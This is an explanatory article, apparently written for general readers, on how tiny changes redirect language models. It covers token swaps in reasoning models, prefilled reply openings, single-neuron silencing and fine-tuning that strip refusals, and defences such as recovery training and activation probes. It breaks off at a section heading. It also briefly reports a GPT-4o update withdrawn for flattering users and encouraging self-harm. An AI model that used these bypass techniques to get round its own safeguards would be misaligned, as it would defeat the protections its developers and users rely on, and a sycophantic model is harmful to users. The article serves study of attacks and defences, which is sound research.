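# How few changes it takes to redirect a language model, and whether that favours defenders or attackers

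## Where a language model can be changed, and by whom

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it writes, including whether it answers or declines a dangerous request, depends on billions of numbers that its developer sets during long and expensive training. Yet researchers have redirected finished models with very small changes, such as replacing a few percent of the words in an answer, holding a single internal unit at a fixed value, or training on one extra example. An intervention is a change that someone makes in order to alter a model's behaviour. Interventions can remove a model's safeguards, add new ones, or correct an arithmetic error.

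### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". The software picks either the likeliest token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end. The software never revises an earlier token, so all later choices are based on text that includes it.

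Most of these choices hardly matter, but Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the ones that do. Their simplest illustration is a story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel". Replacing "hotel" with "spaceship" leads to a different story. A less obvious example concerns the British head of state. A model that has just written that the year is 2021 will name Queen Elizabeth, while one that has written 2024 will name King Charles. To find such points, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write an answer. At each token, they substituted the other tokens that the model had rated as fairly likely and had it finish the answer many times. Across seven tasks they found many "forking tokens", some of them punctuation marks. On one trivia question, the completions favoured the correct name, Robin Tunney, up to the 34th token,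 then switched abruptly to a wrong one, Mia Sara.

Whether a model refuses also seems to be determined early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their "thinking" before they answer. It cut the thinking short at various points, from a fifth of its length upwards, and sampled eight answers from each point. Even very short openings mostly determined whether the model would refuse or comply, and later thinking rarely reversed the outcome.

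### What training leaves inside

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same whatever the user types, so the weights that complete the sentence about Paris also translate German. A developer first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If a user types "How do I bake bread?", a base model may well continue with more questions, because web pages often list questions one after another. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on a few hundred discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the hospital's format.

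Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, bring together three kinds of evidence that post-training is small compared with pretraining. A thousand examples can turn a base model into one that follows instructions well. Fine-tuning can work by training a set of added weights less than 1% the size of the model. A carefully written prompt can get a base model to follow instructions without changing its weights. They take all three as signs that the base model already holds most of the information a task needs, and they propose to measure the remainder in bits. If they are right, this partly explains why small interventions can have large effects, since they mostly select among abilities the model already has. Critics they cite point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more post-training,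 so the idea probably holds better for some behaviours than for others.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, to produce its next-token distribution. They change with every text, while the weights stay fixed. A neuron here means one such number at a fixed place in the network. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) describes a neuron that becomes strongly active when a user asks how to murder someone. When a user asks where to find "a murder of crows", its activation stays low just before the reply begins.

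A direction is a pattern across many activations, with some numbers going up and others down in fixed proportion. Adding a chosen direction while the model runs is called steering, and removing the part of the activations that lies along it is called ablation. One well-known direction separates the requests that a model refuses from those it answers. In a harmless example, *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakened a direction that favours generally common tokens in a small model from Meta, then compared the original and altered models' answers to school maths problems. In three cases the two answers were identical up to one token and then diverged. In one of them, the unmodified model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. The altered model wrote "invited" instead and counted everyone. In all three cases the unmodified model had already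 ranked the better token second or third, so the intervention added no new ability. The cases were hand-picked, so they do not show how often this happens, but they do show how weakening a direction can change one token and thereby the answer.

### Five places to intervene

Who can make such changes depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model.

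| Place | Example | Who can reach it in a hosted model | Who can reach it in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | An instruction ahead of the user's question | Any user | Anyone who runs it |
| Output tokens | Writing the first words of the reply | The provider, and customers where the provider allows it | Anyone who runs it |
| Activations | Weakening a direction | The provider | Anyone who runs it |
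| Weights | Fine-tuning | The provider, and customers through a fine-tuning service if there is one | Anyone with a copy |
| Training data | Adding or filtering documents | The provider, and outsiders whose web pages the provider collects | The developer and the same outsiders for the original training; anyone for further training |

Customers of hosted models have fewer ways to change a model's behaviour than they once did. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that developers write the opening of a reply and let the model continue, to fix a data format or keep a character consistent in role-play. By October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), such a request could return an error on the new Claude Haiku 5.5, and so could using the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. Token probabilities have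 also become harder to get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support them, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Several studies have tampered with models through such services, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Each of these restrictions takes a tool away from attackers and from people with ordinary uses for it.

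The provider of a hosted model keeps access to all five places, which gives defenders an advantage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring that covers a user's input, the model's internal computations and its output. Of these three, an outside attacker can normally change only the input.

This advantage disappears with an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use the filters that came with it, and the developer cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its hosted GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, in the same way.

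A single model can appear in both columns of the table. The Chinese company Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 as a hosted service and also publishes its weights. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai can add safeguards to its own service, but they don't apply to copies running on other people's hardware. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. Publishing weights also helps research, because outsiders can study a model's activations only if they have its weights. All seven models in the single-neuron experiments were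 open-weight.

### What counts as success

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. This rate is not very informative on its own. A model that refuses every request scores zero, so careful studies also report over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests. A damaged model may stop refusing because it has lost most of its abilities, so researchers also test general ability, most often with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law.

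Kazemi and colleagues show why the last test is needed. They silenced a neuron in two ways that would be hard to tell apart by attack success alone. When they used one fixed value for every prompt, the models answered 91.7% of harmful test requests on average, and their MMLU scores fell by 8.8 percentage points. When the size of the change depended on how active the neuron was on each prompt, the models answered 90.4%, and MMLU fell by only 0.6 points.

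Someone or something also has to decide which replies count as successes. Early studies searched replies for stock phrases of refusal. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) says this method often misjudges replies, and Kazemi and colleagues chose not to use it in their own experiments. The search can count a reply as a refusal because it opens with "I'm sorry", even if the harmful content follows. It can also count a reply as a success when the reply drifts onto a safe topic and never answers, because it contains none of the stock phrases.

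Language models now do most of the judging of whether an attack succeeded, and their verdicts differ widely. For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 replies to attacks, excluding those with an obvious apology, and labelled by hand whether each one gave a complete answer to the harmful question. Eight existing judging methods agreed with the labels between 29% and 81% of the time. By the human labels, 73 of the replies (22%) were successes. The published error rates imply that one judge flagged about 305 (92%) as successes, because it tended to accept any reply that sounded willing. Another flagged none and still scored 78% for accuracy, since most of the replies were failures. Huang and colleagues' own method reached 97%, though on a test set they built and labelled by their own criterion.

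Even a judge with a respectable accuracy can distort a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose two models each truly give way half the time, and a judge assesses 80% of each model's replies correctly. If t is 76% and f is 16% for the first model, its measured rate is 46%. If t is 90% and f is 30% for the second, its measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe, but the difference comes entirely from the judge.

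The number of tries matters at least as much. If a request succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. One published comparison gave one attack that many tries per request and its rival only one. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, without using any attack, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Some of these requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

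### Afresh for each answer, or once for all

Some interventions affect only one answer. Someone who replaces a few tokens in a reply has to find new replacements for the next question. Changes to weights or training data affect every later answer. Changes to activations can do either, but both versions of the single-neuron intervention are lasting, because the neuron has to be found only once and a fixed rule then applies to every prompt, even where the rule first takes a measurement from the prompt.

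Other people can also reuse a lasting change to a model. Once somebody has fine-tuned an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, others can download it without knowing how the change works. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have altered to disable safeguards. Defenders benefit from reuse too, because a provider that finds a good safeguard can apply it to every customer.

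Attackers and defenders often work with the same part of the model. When Kazemi and colleagues held a neuron at a fixed value, refusals largely stopped. They then left the same kind of neuron unchanged and read its value to detect harmful requests. In one model, this caught 95% of harmful requests on a standard test, compared with 83% for a purpose-built safety classifier, but it also raised more false alarms. Whether attack or defence is easier, and for whom, remains an open question.

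## Swapping a few percent of the tokens in a reasoning model's answers

Mathematics is convenient for testing how much a few tokens matter, because a program can mark the answers. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, compared the company's open-weight base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. In this training, the model writes many solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. The tokens in correct solutions then become more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely. One version, SimpleRL, had tight limits on how far training could move it from the base model. The other, DAPO, had looser limits and became much better at mathematics.

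The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students with 30 problems a year. Each model answered every problem 32 times. On the 2024 problems, the base model was right 8% of the time, SimpleRL 26% and DAPO 45%. The researchers wanted to know how many of a trained model's tokens the base model would need to score as well.

### Finding where two models disagree

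Two models can read the same unfinished solution, and each then produces its own next-token distribution. Meng and colleagues measured the gap between the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the base model's distribution, Q the trained model's, and M the average of the two. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL(P ‖ M) is the sum, over all tokens v, of P(v) log(P(v)/M(v)). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly M predicts tokens drawn from P. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when they have no possible token in common. Suppose the base model gives "So" a probability of 60% and "Let" 40%. If the trained model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.005. If it gives them 30% and 70%, the divergence is about 0.046.

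The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. The way of measuring somewhat inflates these shares, because the software picked only from the likeliest tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, and the researchers ignored the rest when they computed the divergence. For example, if the base model gives a token 72% and the trained model gives it 99%, this counts as no change. However, the changes were still concentrated in a small share of positions when the researchers repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions.

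The divergence was highest on average near the start of an answer and rose again slightly near the end. Numerals and operators mostly stayed the same, while common function words and words that organise the reasoning changed more often. However, the word alone poorly predicts how much the two models diverge. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with a large divergence, but the models agreed closely in most places it occurred.

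One model writes the answer, and at every step the software computes both models' next-token distributions. If the divergence between them exceeds a threshold ε, the software draws the next token from the other model instead. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024 the threshold was 0.03, so in the example above the 30/70 split would trigger a swap and the 50/50 split would not. Some swaps change nothing because both models pick the same token. In this setting the software took about 75 tokens per answer from the trained model, and only 38 of those swaps changed the token.

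### What the swaps did to the scores

The table counts only real changes, averaged over answers.

| Exam | Trained version | Tokens inserted | Changes per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model's, into base answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base model's, into trained answers | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
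| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model's, into base answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base model's, into trained answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model's, into base answers | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base model's, into trained answers | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained model's, into base answers | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
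| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base model's, into trained answers | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

With SimpleRL, 38 changed tokens raised the average from about 2.5 to 7.5 problems out of 30. In the opposite direction, swapping 29 of the base model's tokens into SimpleRL's answers cancelled everything it had gained from training. DAPO needed more changes, partly because it had more to gain and partly because its answers were longer. Judging by the counts and percentages, they were very roughly 3,600 tokens long, compared with 1,000 for SimpleRL.

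On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 inserted tokens scored higher than SimpleRL. The researchers suggest that mixing the two models' tokens can avoid some of the trained model's mistakes. But the difference is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam, so it is weak evidence.

They also limited the number of swaps and let the first model finish alone once the limit was reached. The first few swaps already had a measurable effect, and accuracy changed gradually as the limit rose. The gain therefore comes from many small decisions spread over the solution. The choice of positions matters a great deal, because accuracy rose much more slowly when the software inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions.

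### Why an ordinary word can redirect a solution

Most of the substituted tokens look harmless, and a human reader would often consider the two options interchangeable. The other two school maths problems in *The Direction of Ignorance* show how the choice can still determine the rest of a solution. In one, the unmodified model put a full stop after "$20 to copy" and then did not account for the ten copies of the manuscript. The altered model wrote "one" instead of the full stop, so it still had to deal with the number of copies. In the other problem, a solution that began with "The" left out the 24-week duration, while one that began with "Each" included it.

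Bigelow and colleagues found forks at choices as slight as "that" or "who". They suggest that such forks may be a sign that a model has not planned its final answer, and that the answer takes shape as the model produces each token. If so, a small word can matter because it comes when several outcomes are still possible.

The tokens that reinforcement learning promotes are seldom unusual for the base model. Where the two models' predictions diverged widely, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases it was already the base model's first choice, and training had only changed its probability. For DAPO, about 5% of these first choices had a probability below 1% in the base model. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare promotions may still be important, since they are more common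 in the stronger model.

This pattern follows from how the training works. The model learns from solutions that it has written itself, so a token has to turn up in one of them before training can reward it. A second paper from the same Alibaba team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), explains why the changes are also concentrated in few places. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training described above.) Let π be the probability that the model gives to a token it has just written, and let w be the weight that the training method attaches to it, which is larger when the solution did unusually well or badly. The total push on the scores from which the model computes its probabilities is then

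2|w|(1 − π).

For the same w, a token with a probability of 20% produces a push 80 times as large as one with a probability of 99%, so confident predictions barely move. When the researchers kept the least likely tokens out of the solutions used for training, the model improved much less.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, shifts far more positions than reinforcement learning does. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples and found larger divergences throughout the answers, along with more tokens from outside the base model's top three. In a comparison with equal data and training steps, fine-tuning also changed the weights about two and a half times as much as reinforcement learning did. However, the 42,000 examples came from a dataset built from the answers of another model, DeepSeek-R1, whereas reinforcement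 learning uses the model's own text. The broader changes may come partly from imitating DeepSeek-R1's style, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the training method.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found a similar divide by steering activations. Steering a base model closed about 76% of the gap to models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but it could not fully reproduce models that had learned from another model's solutions. So the finding that small changes suffice applies to one kind of training and may not hold for reasoning models in general.

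### What the small number of tokens leaves out

The swapping experiment does not establish that the base model could already solve these problems and only needed a few hints, because finding the 38 positions requires the trained model. The software has to run both 32-billion-parameter models at every step of every answer, which takes more computation than running the trained model alone, and anyone who can do this already has the trained model. Training it also takes a lot of computation. Meng and colleagues report that a single training run on a newer Qwen model of the same size took more than 140,000 GPU-hours.

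The swapping rule also guarantees part of the result. When the rule uses KL divergence with threshold ε, the researchers prove that

KL(mixed ‖ trained) ≤ ε × E[N₀],

where the left side compares the probabilities of whole answers and E[N₀] is the average number of positions that the rule leaves alone. As ε approaches zero, the mixed answers have to become the trained model's answers. They prove a similar bound for a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It was therefore certain that enough swaps would recover the trained model's accuracy. What the experiment adds is that so few were enough.

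A few tokens can also carry a lot of information relative to the answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes ten bits to specify. If each of 38 swaps settled a choice between just two words, together they could carry 38 bits. In principle, the trained model could do the hard reasoning and pass on enough information to determine the answer. Most of the swapped tokens look ordinary, which makes this less likely, but the accuracy figures alone can't rule it out.

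A better test is to see how much of the trained model one can remove. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, tried this with four pairs of smaller models on 500 competition problems. Each model always chose its most likely token, and the trained model's choice differed from the base model's at between 1% and 4% of positions. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever they differed gave exactly the trained model's score, as it must, because this reproduces the trained model's text. Their control is more informative, because inserting a random token from the base model's top 20 candidates worked no better than leaving the base model alone, which shows that the choice of token matters.

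They then looked for the right positions without consulting the trained model. For this they used the base model's entropy,

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The software inserted the trained model's first choice wherever the entropy passed a threshold, which happened at 1.2% to 8.3% of positions. For one pair of models, this matched the trained model's accuracy. It came close for a second pair and recovered a good part of the gain for the other two. A base model's own uncertainty therefore shows fairly well where to intervene, though the replacement tokens still came from the trained model.

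In the Alibaba team's second paper, which tested several pairs of models on AIME 2024, matching the trained model's accuracy required replacing between 5% and 30% of the tokens, depending on how the software chose the positions. The best rule, which took about 10%, replaced tokens that training had made much less likely, so it again requires both models. Choosing positions by entropy took clearly more replacements. This fits with Meng and colleagues' observation that DAPO sometimes overrides the base model's confident predictions.

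Akgül and colleagues did without the trained model altogether. They trained a small set of added weights on the base model's own right and wrong solutions to 50 problems, mainly adjusting the tokens at positions where the model was uncertain. This cost between $4 and $25 per model. Average scores on six maths tests were close to those of published models trained by reinforcement learning, one of which had cost an estimated $103,000 to train. On AIME 2024, however, their version of Qwen2.5-32B scored only 11.7%. The two published models in their comparison that used the same base model each scored 6.7%, but DAPO, which also used it, reached 45% in the Alibaba tests. The two teams tested differently, and the base model scored 1.7% in one team's tests and 8% in the other's, but that explains only a small part of the gap. This method has matched modest gains from reinforcement learning, but there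 is no sign yet that it can match the largest ones.

### Earlier evidence from instruction training

The idea that post-training alters few tokens is older than these reasoning models. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with versions trained to act as assistants. They had an assistant model answer 1,000 requests and checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. Lower-ranked tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words that carried knowledge usually stayed the same. In one answer about a dog breed, nearly all the tokens giving the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were also the base model's first choices.

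The differences were largest at the start of an answer and faded as it went on, which helps explain why refusals depend so heavily on their opening words. Lin and colleagues also showed that a fixed prompt with three example answers could make some base models follow instructions about as well as their trained versions.

Their measurement makes the base model look more like the assistant model than it would on its own, because it was given an answer that the assistant had already begun. Once a text starts with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model is very likely to continue like an assistant. They also compared rankings without exchanging any tokens, so they could show which tokens differ but not how much each difference matters. The swapping experiments make those exchanges and measure the effect, at least for mathematics.

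### Controlling one token and controlling a behaviour

Other researchers have studied what a few tokens in the input can do. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took their approach from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can bring a system to a desired state. They call an output y reachable from a fixed text x₀ if placing some prompt of at most k tokens before x₀ makes the model produce y. They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and had a program search for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the model's top prediction.

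The search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, from the most likely token to the least, the success rate for one model, Falcon-7b, was only 46%. These figures are minimums, since the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. Among the targets it reached, less likely tokens did not generally need longer prompts, and some of the least likely needed only four tokens or fewer.

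They also proved a limit on how far a prompt can shift the output of a single attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. If the fixed text pulls the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The limit rises in proportion to k, so a longer prompt can overcome a stronger pull.

Making a model produce one chosen token is a much weaker result than changing its behaviour. The search found a separate prompt for each passage and target, whereas making a model polite, or stopping it from refusing, takes one intervention that works on unseen requests. Longer outputs are also harder to reach. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens. If the model always outputs the most likely token, each prompt leads to one continuation, so prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of the possible eleven-token continuations.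 Nearly all of those continuations are gibberish, so we can infer little about sensible text from this limit, but success with one token does not automatically extend to whole answers. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work.

Later research addresses the harder question. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and extends the idea of control from prompts to edits of a model's weights and activations. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies properties of a whole output, such as length or formality, over several turns of conversation. It counts a result as controllable if it can be reached from at least 90% of the possible opening texts, a definition closer to what people usually mean by control.

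Models can fail even simple requests by this standard. Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the models could cover the whole scale within five turns without examples, but two could when given five examples, although they often overshot the target after feedback. Larger models did better in a test of several sizes of Qwen, but the largest, with 14 billion parameters, still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

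## The first few tokens of an answer

A few words can easily decide whether a model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to two older chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma began 97% with "I am unable". The researchers argue that safety training mainly changes these opening tokens and leaves the model's later predictions close to those of the base model. They call this shallow safety alignment, where alignment means making a model behave as its developer intends.

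### Comparing two models position by position

To compare a safety-trained model with its base model, the researchers needed a text that both could read. If each model wrote its own reply, the trained one would refuse immediately, and its treatment of the later parts of a harmful answer would stay hidden. They therefore used harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 that had lost its safeguards. At position k, both models read the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer y, and each predicted the next token. The gap between the two predictions is

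KL(trained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)),

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For both model families it was large at the first few positions and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, a safety-trained model continues it much as its base model would.

Such a model can still look safe in ordinary tests, because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

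P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token).

Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of starting a certain harmful answer and, once it has started, a 90% chance of completing it. If training lowers the chance of starting to 0.1% but leaves the chance of completing unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls from 45% to 0.09%. But anyone who can supply the first token still gets the rest 90% of the time.

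Qi and colleagues started base models' replies with the opening of a refusal. Without it, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. The figure fell to 14% when the reply began with "I apologize" and to 2% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". People seldom decline to provide something in writing and then provide it, so the base model had already learned the pattern. The same openings would presumably also stop it from answering harmless requests, such as one for a bread recipe.

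When Llama-2-7B-Chat had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from almost zero to 42%. With forty tokens it reached 57%, so most of the effect came from the first five.

Several other attacks work for the same reason. Some attackers use a program to find text that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to open its answer willingly. They can ignore the rest of the answer because the model supplies it. Others sample many replies with unusual settings until one doesn't open with a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the opening tokens most. When Qi and colleagues strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens during such fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 5% instead of 89%.

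### Why training stops at the opening

The training data partly explains this. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, and hardly anyone writes a reply that starts to comply and then stops. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning doesn't supply the missing examples, because it scores the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces harmful openings, so training rarely gets to penalise them.

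The model trains on whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, yet mostly the first few tokens change. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because the base model can already write the rest. They call the tendency of a model that writes token by token to continue whatever the text has begun "autoregressive consistency". By their definition, a model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small number ε, there is a position after which it always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

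As in reinforcement learning on mathematics, training barely changes the probabilities of tokens the model already predicts confidently. When a model learns to imitate a written text, the push on its scores is 2(1 − p) for a token of probability p. The push is 1.96 for a refusal's first word if the base model gives it a probability of 2%, and 0.04 for a word in the third sentence if the model gives it 98%. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general version. Under their assumption, the later tokens' contribution to the weight changes shrinks in proportion to √ε, and it stays small over many training steps if the steps are small enough. The result also covers training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

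Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured two base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 50%. By the formula above, a token at 50% still produces half the maximum push. The researchers argue that in ordinary prose the remaining probability falls largely on other wordings of the same thing. If so, training on the later tokens would change the style of a refusal without making the model more likely to refuse. That is plausible, but the averages can't confirm it. The theorem therefore explains why the effect is stronger at the start of an answer better than it explains how much stronger it is.

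The theory goes beyond shallow alignment by also predicting that harmful text should redirect a model anywhere in a reply, because the model carries on with whatever the text has begun. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and a newer Gemma model then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. A long, proper refusal before the passage did not prevent this.

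### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by writing 256 in which a reply begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then breaks off and refuses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, mixed with the model's own answers to harmless requests to preserve its other behaviour. The attack success rate fell from 42% to 3% when the reply was started with five harmful tokens, and from 57% to 5% with forty. The success rate of attacks that optimise the wording of the input fell less, from 37% to 18% on the same requests. The model's general quality, measured by having another model compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, dropped only slightly.

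Lyu and colleagues compared this remedy with one of their own. During training, their method tests a harmful passage at 32 random positions in a refusal, picks the position where the model is most likely to continue the passage, and trains the model to refuse from there. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordered from the shortest harmful passages to the longest.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
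|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on more ordinary refusals barely helped. Both kinds of recovery training helped a lot, and each worked best against the kind of harmful text used in its training. On the newer Gemma model, training on openings was clearly the better defence against harmful openings.

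Recovery training also becomes less effective the further a model is into a harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) made a Gemma model with this training continue after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training "merely pushes the failure point deeper". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

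### Guarding a reply while the model writes it

The smallest change a provider can make to a reply, without retraining the model, is to fix a single token. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found that eight models, including GPT-5.1, each began at least 86% of their refusals with "I". Their defence makes every reply begin with a token drawn from the openings of the model's own refusals, which is nearly always "I". The model can still continue with "I can help with that", so harmless requests usually get an answer.

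Gu and colleagues tested this defence against eight attacks on four open-weight models. On Vicuna-7B, one of the weaker models, one attack's success rate fell from 98% to zero, but another's fell only from 100% to 46%. They measured success by searching replies for refusal phrases, which is crude, but a manual check of 50 supposedly safe replies per model found no harmful continuations. Over-refusal rose by one or two percentage points on three of the models and from 12% to 21% on the fourth. The defence barely affected speed or mathematics scores. In coding, however, Qwen2.5's score fell from 72% to 63%, even after a program had removed the extra introductory sentences. That drop would matter to a programmer, although the researchers call such losses extremely marginal.

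Any-Depth Alignment, a method from Zhang and colleagues, can intervene at any point in a reply. Chat software surrounds each message with marker tokens that users never see, some of which indicate the start of the assistant's turn. During safety training, the refusal always comes directly after these start markers. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting them again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as if it were starting a new reply.

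In the simpler version, the software copies the unfinished reply at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens. It adds the markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues the original reply.

The other version inserts the markers and, without waiting for the model to write more, applies a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the researchers trained on about 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations. The probe classified held-out examples with more than 99.5% accuracy. Probes that read the last ordinary token of the reply were consistently less accurate. Harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart directly after the request, but at the inserted markers they became easier to distinguish as the reply went on.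 This makes sense for attacks that disguise a request, because the answer eventually has to become explicit.

After 500 harmful tokens, the simpler version made the Gemma model refuse 79% to 94% of the time, and the probe caught at least 99.7% of the harmful replies. The comparison with recovery training slightly favours the probe, which only had to flag the reply, while the retrained model had to produce a recognisable refusal phrase within 50 tokens, but the gap is too large for this to explain much of it. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probe raised a false alarm 0.4% of the time. It also adds little computation, because it reuses work the model has already done. A check on a 10,000-token reply took about 25 milliseconds, compared with nearly 500 for a separate safety model.

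The probe also cut the success rate of four attacks on the Gemma model from over 50% to 2%. All four were existing methods for getting past a model's refusals. An attacker who knew about the probe could look for inputs that also fool it, which would be a harder test.

### Five learned tokens before the input

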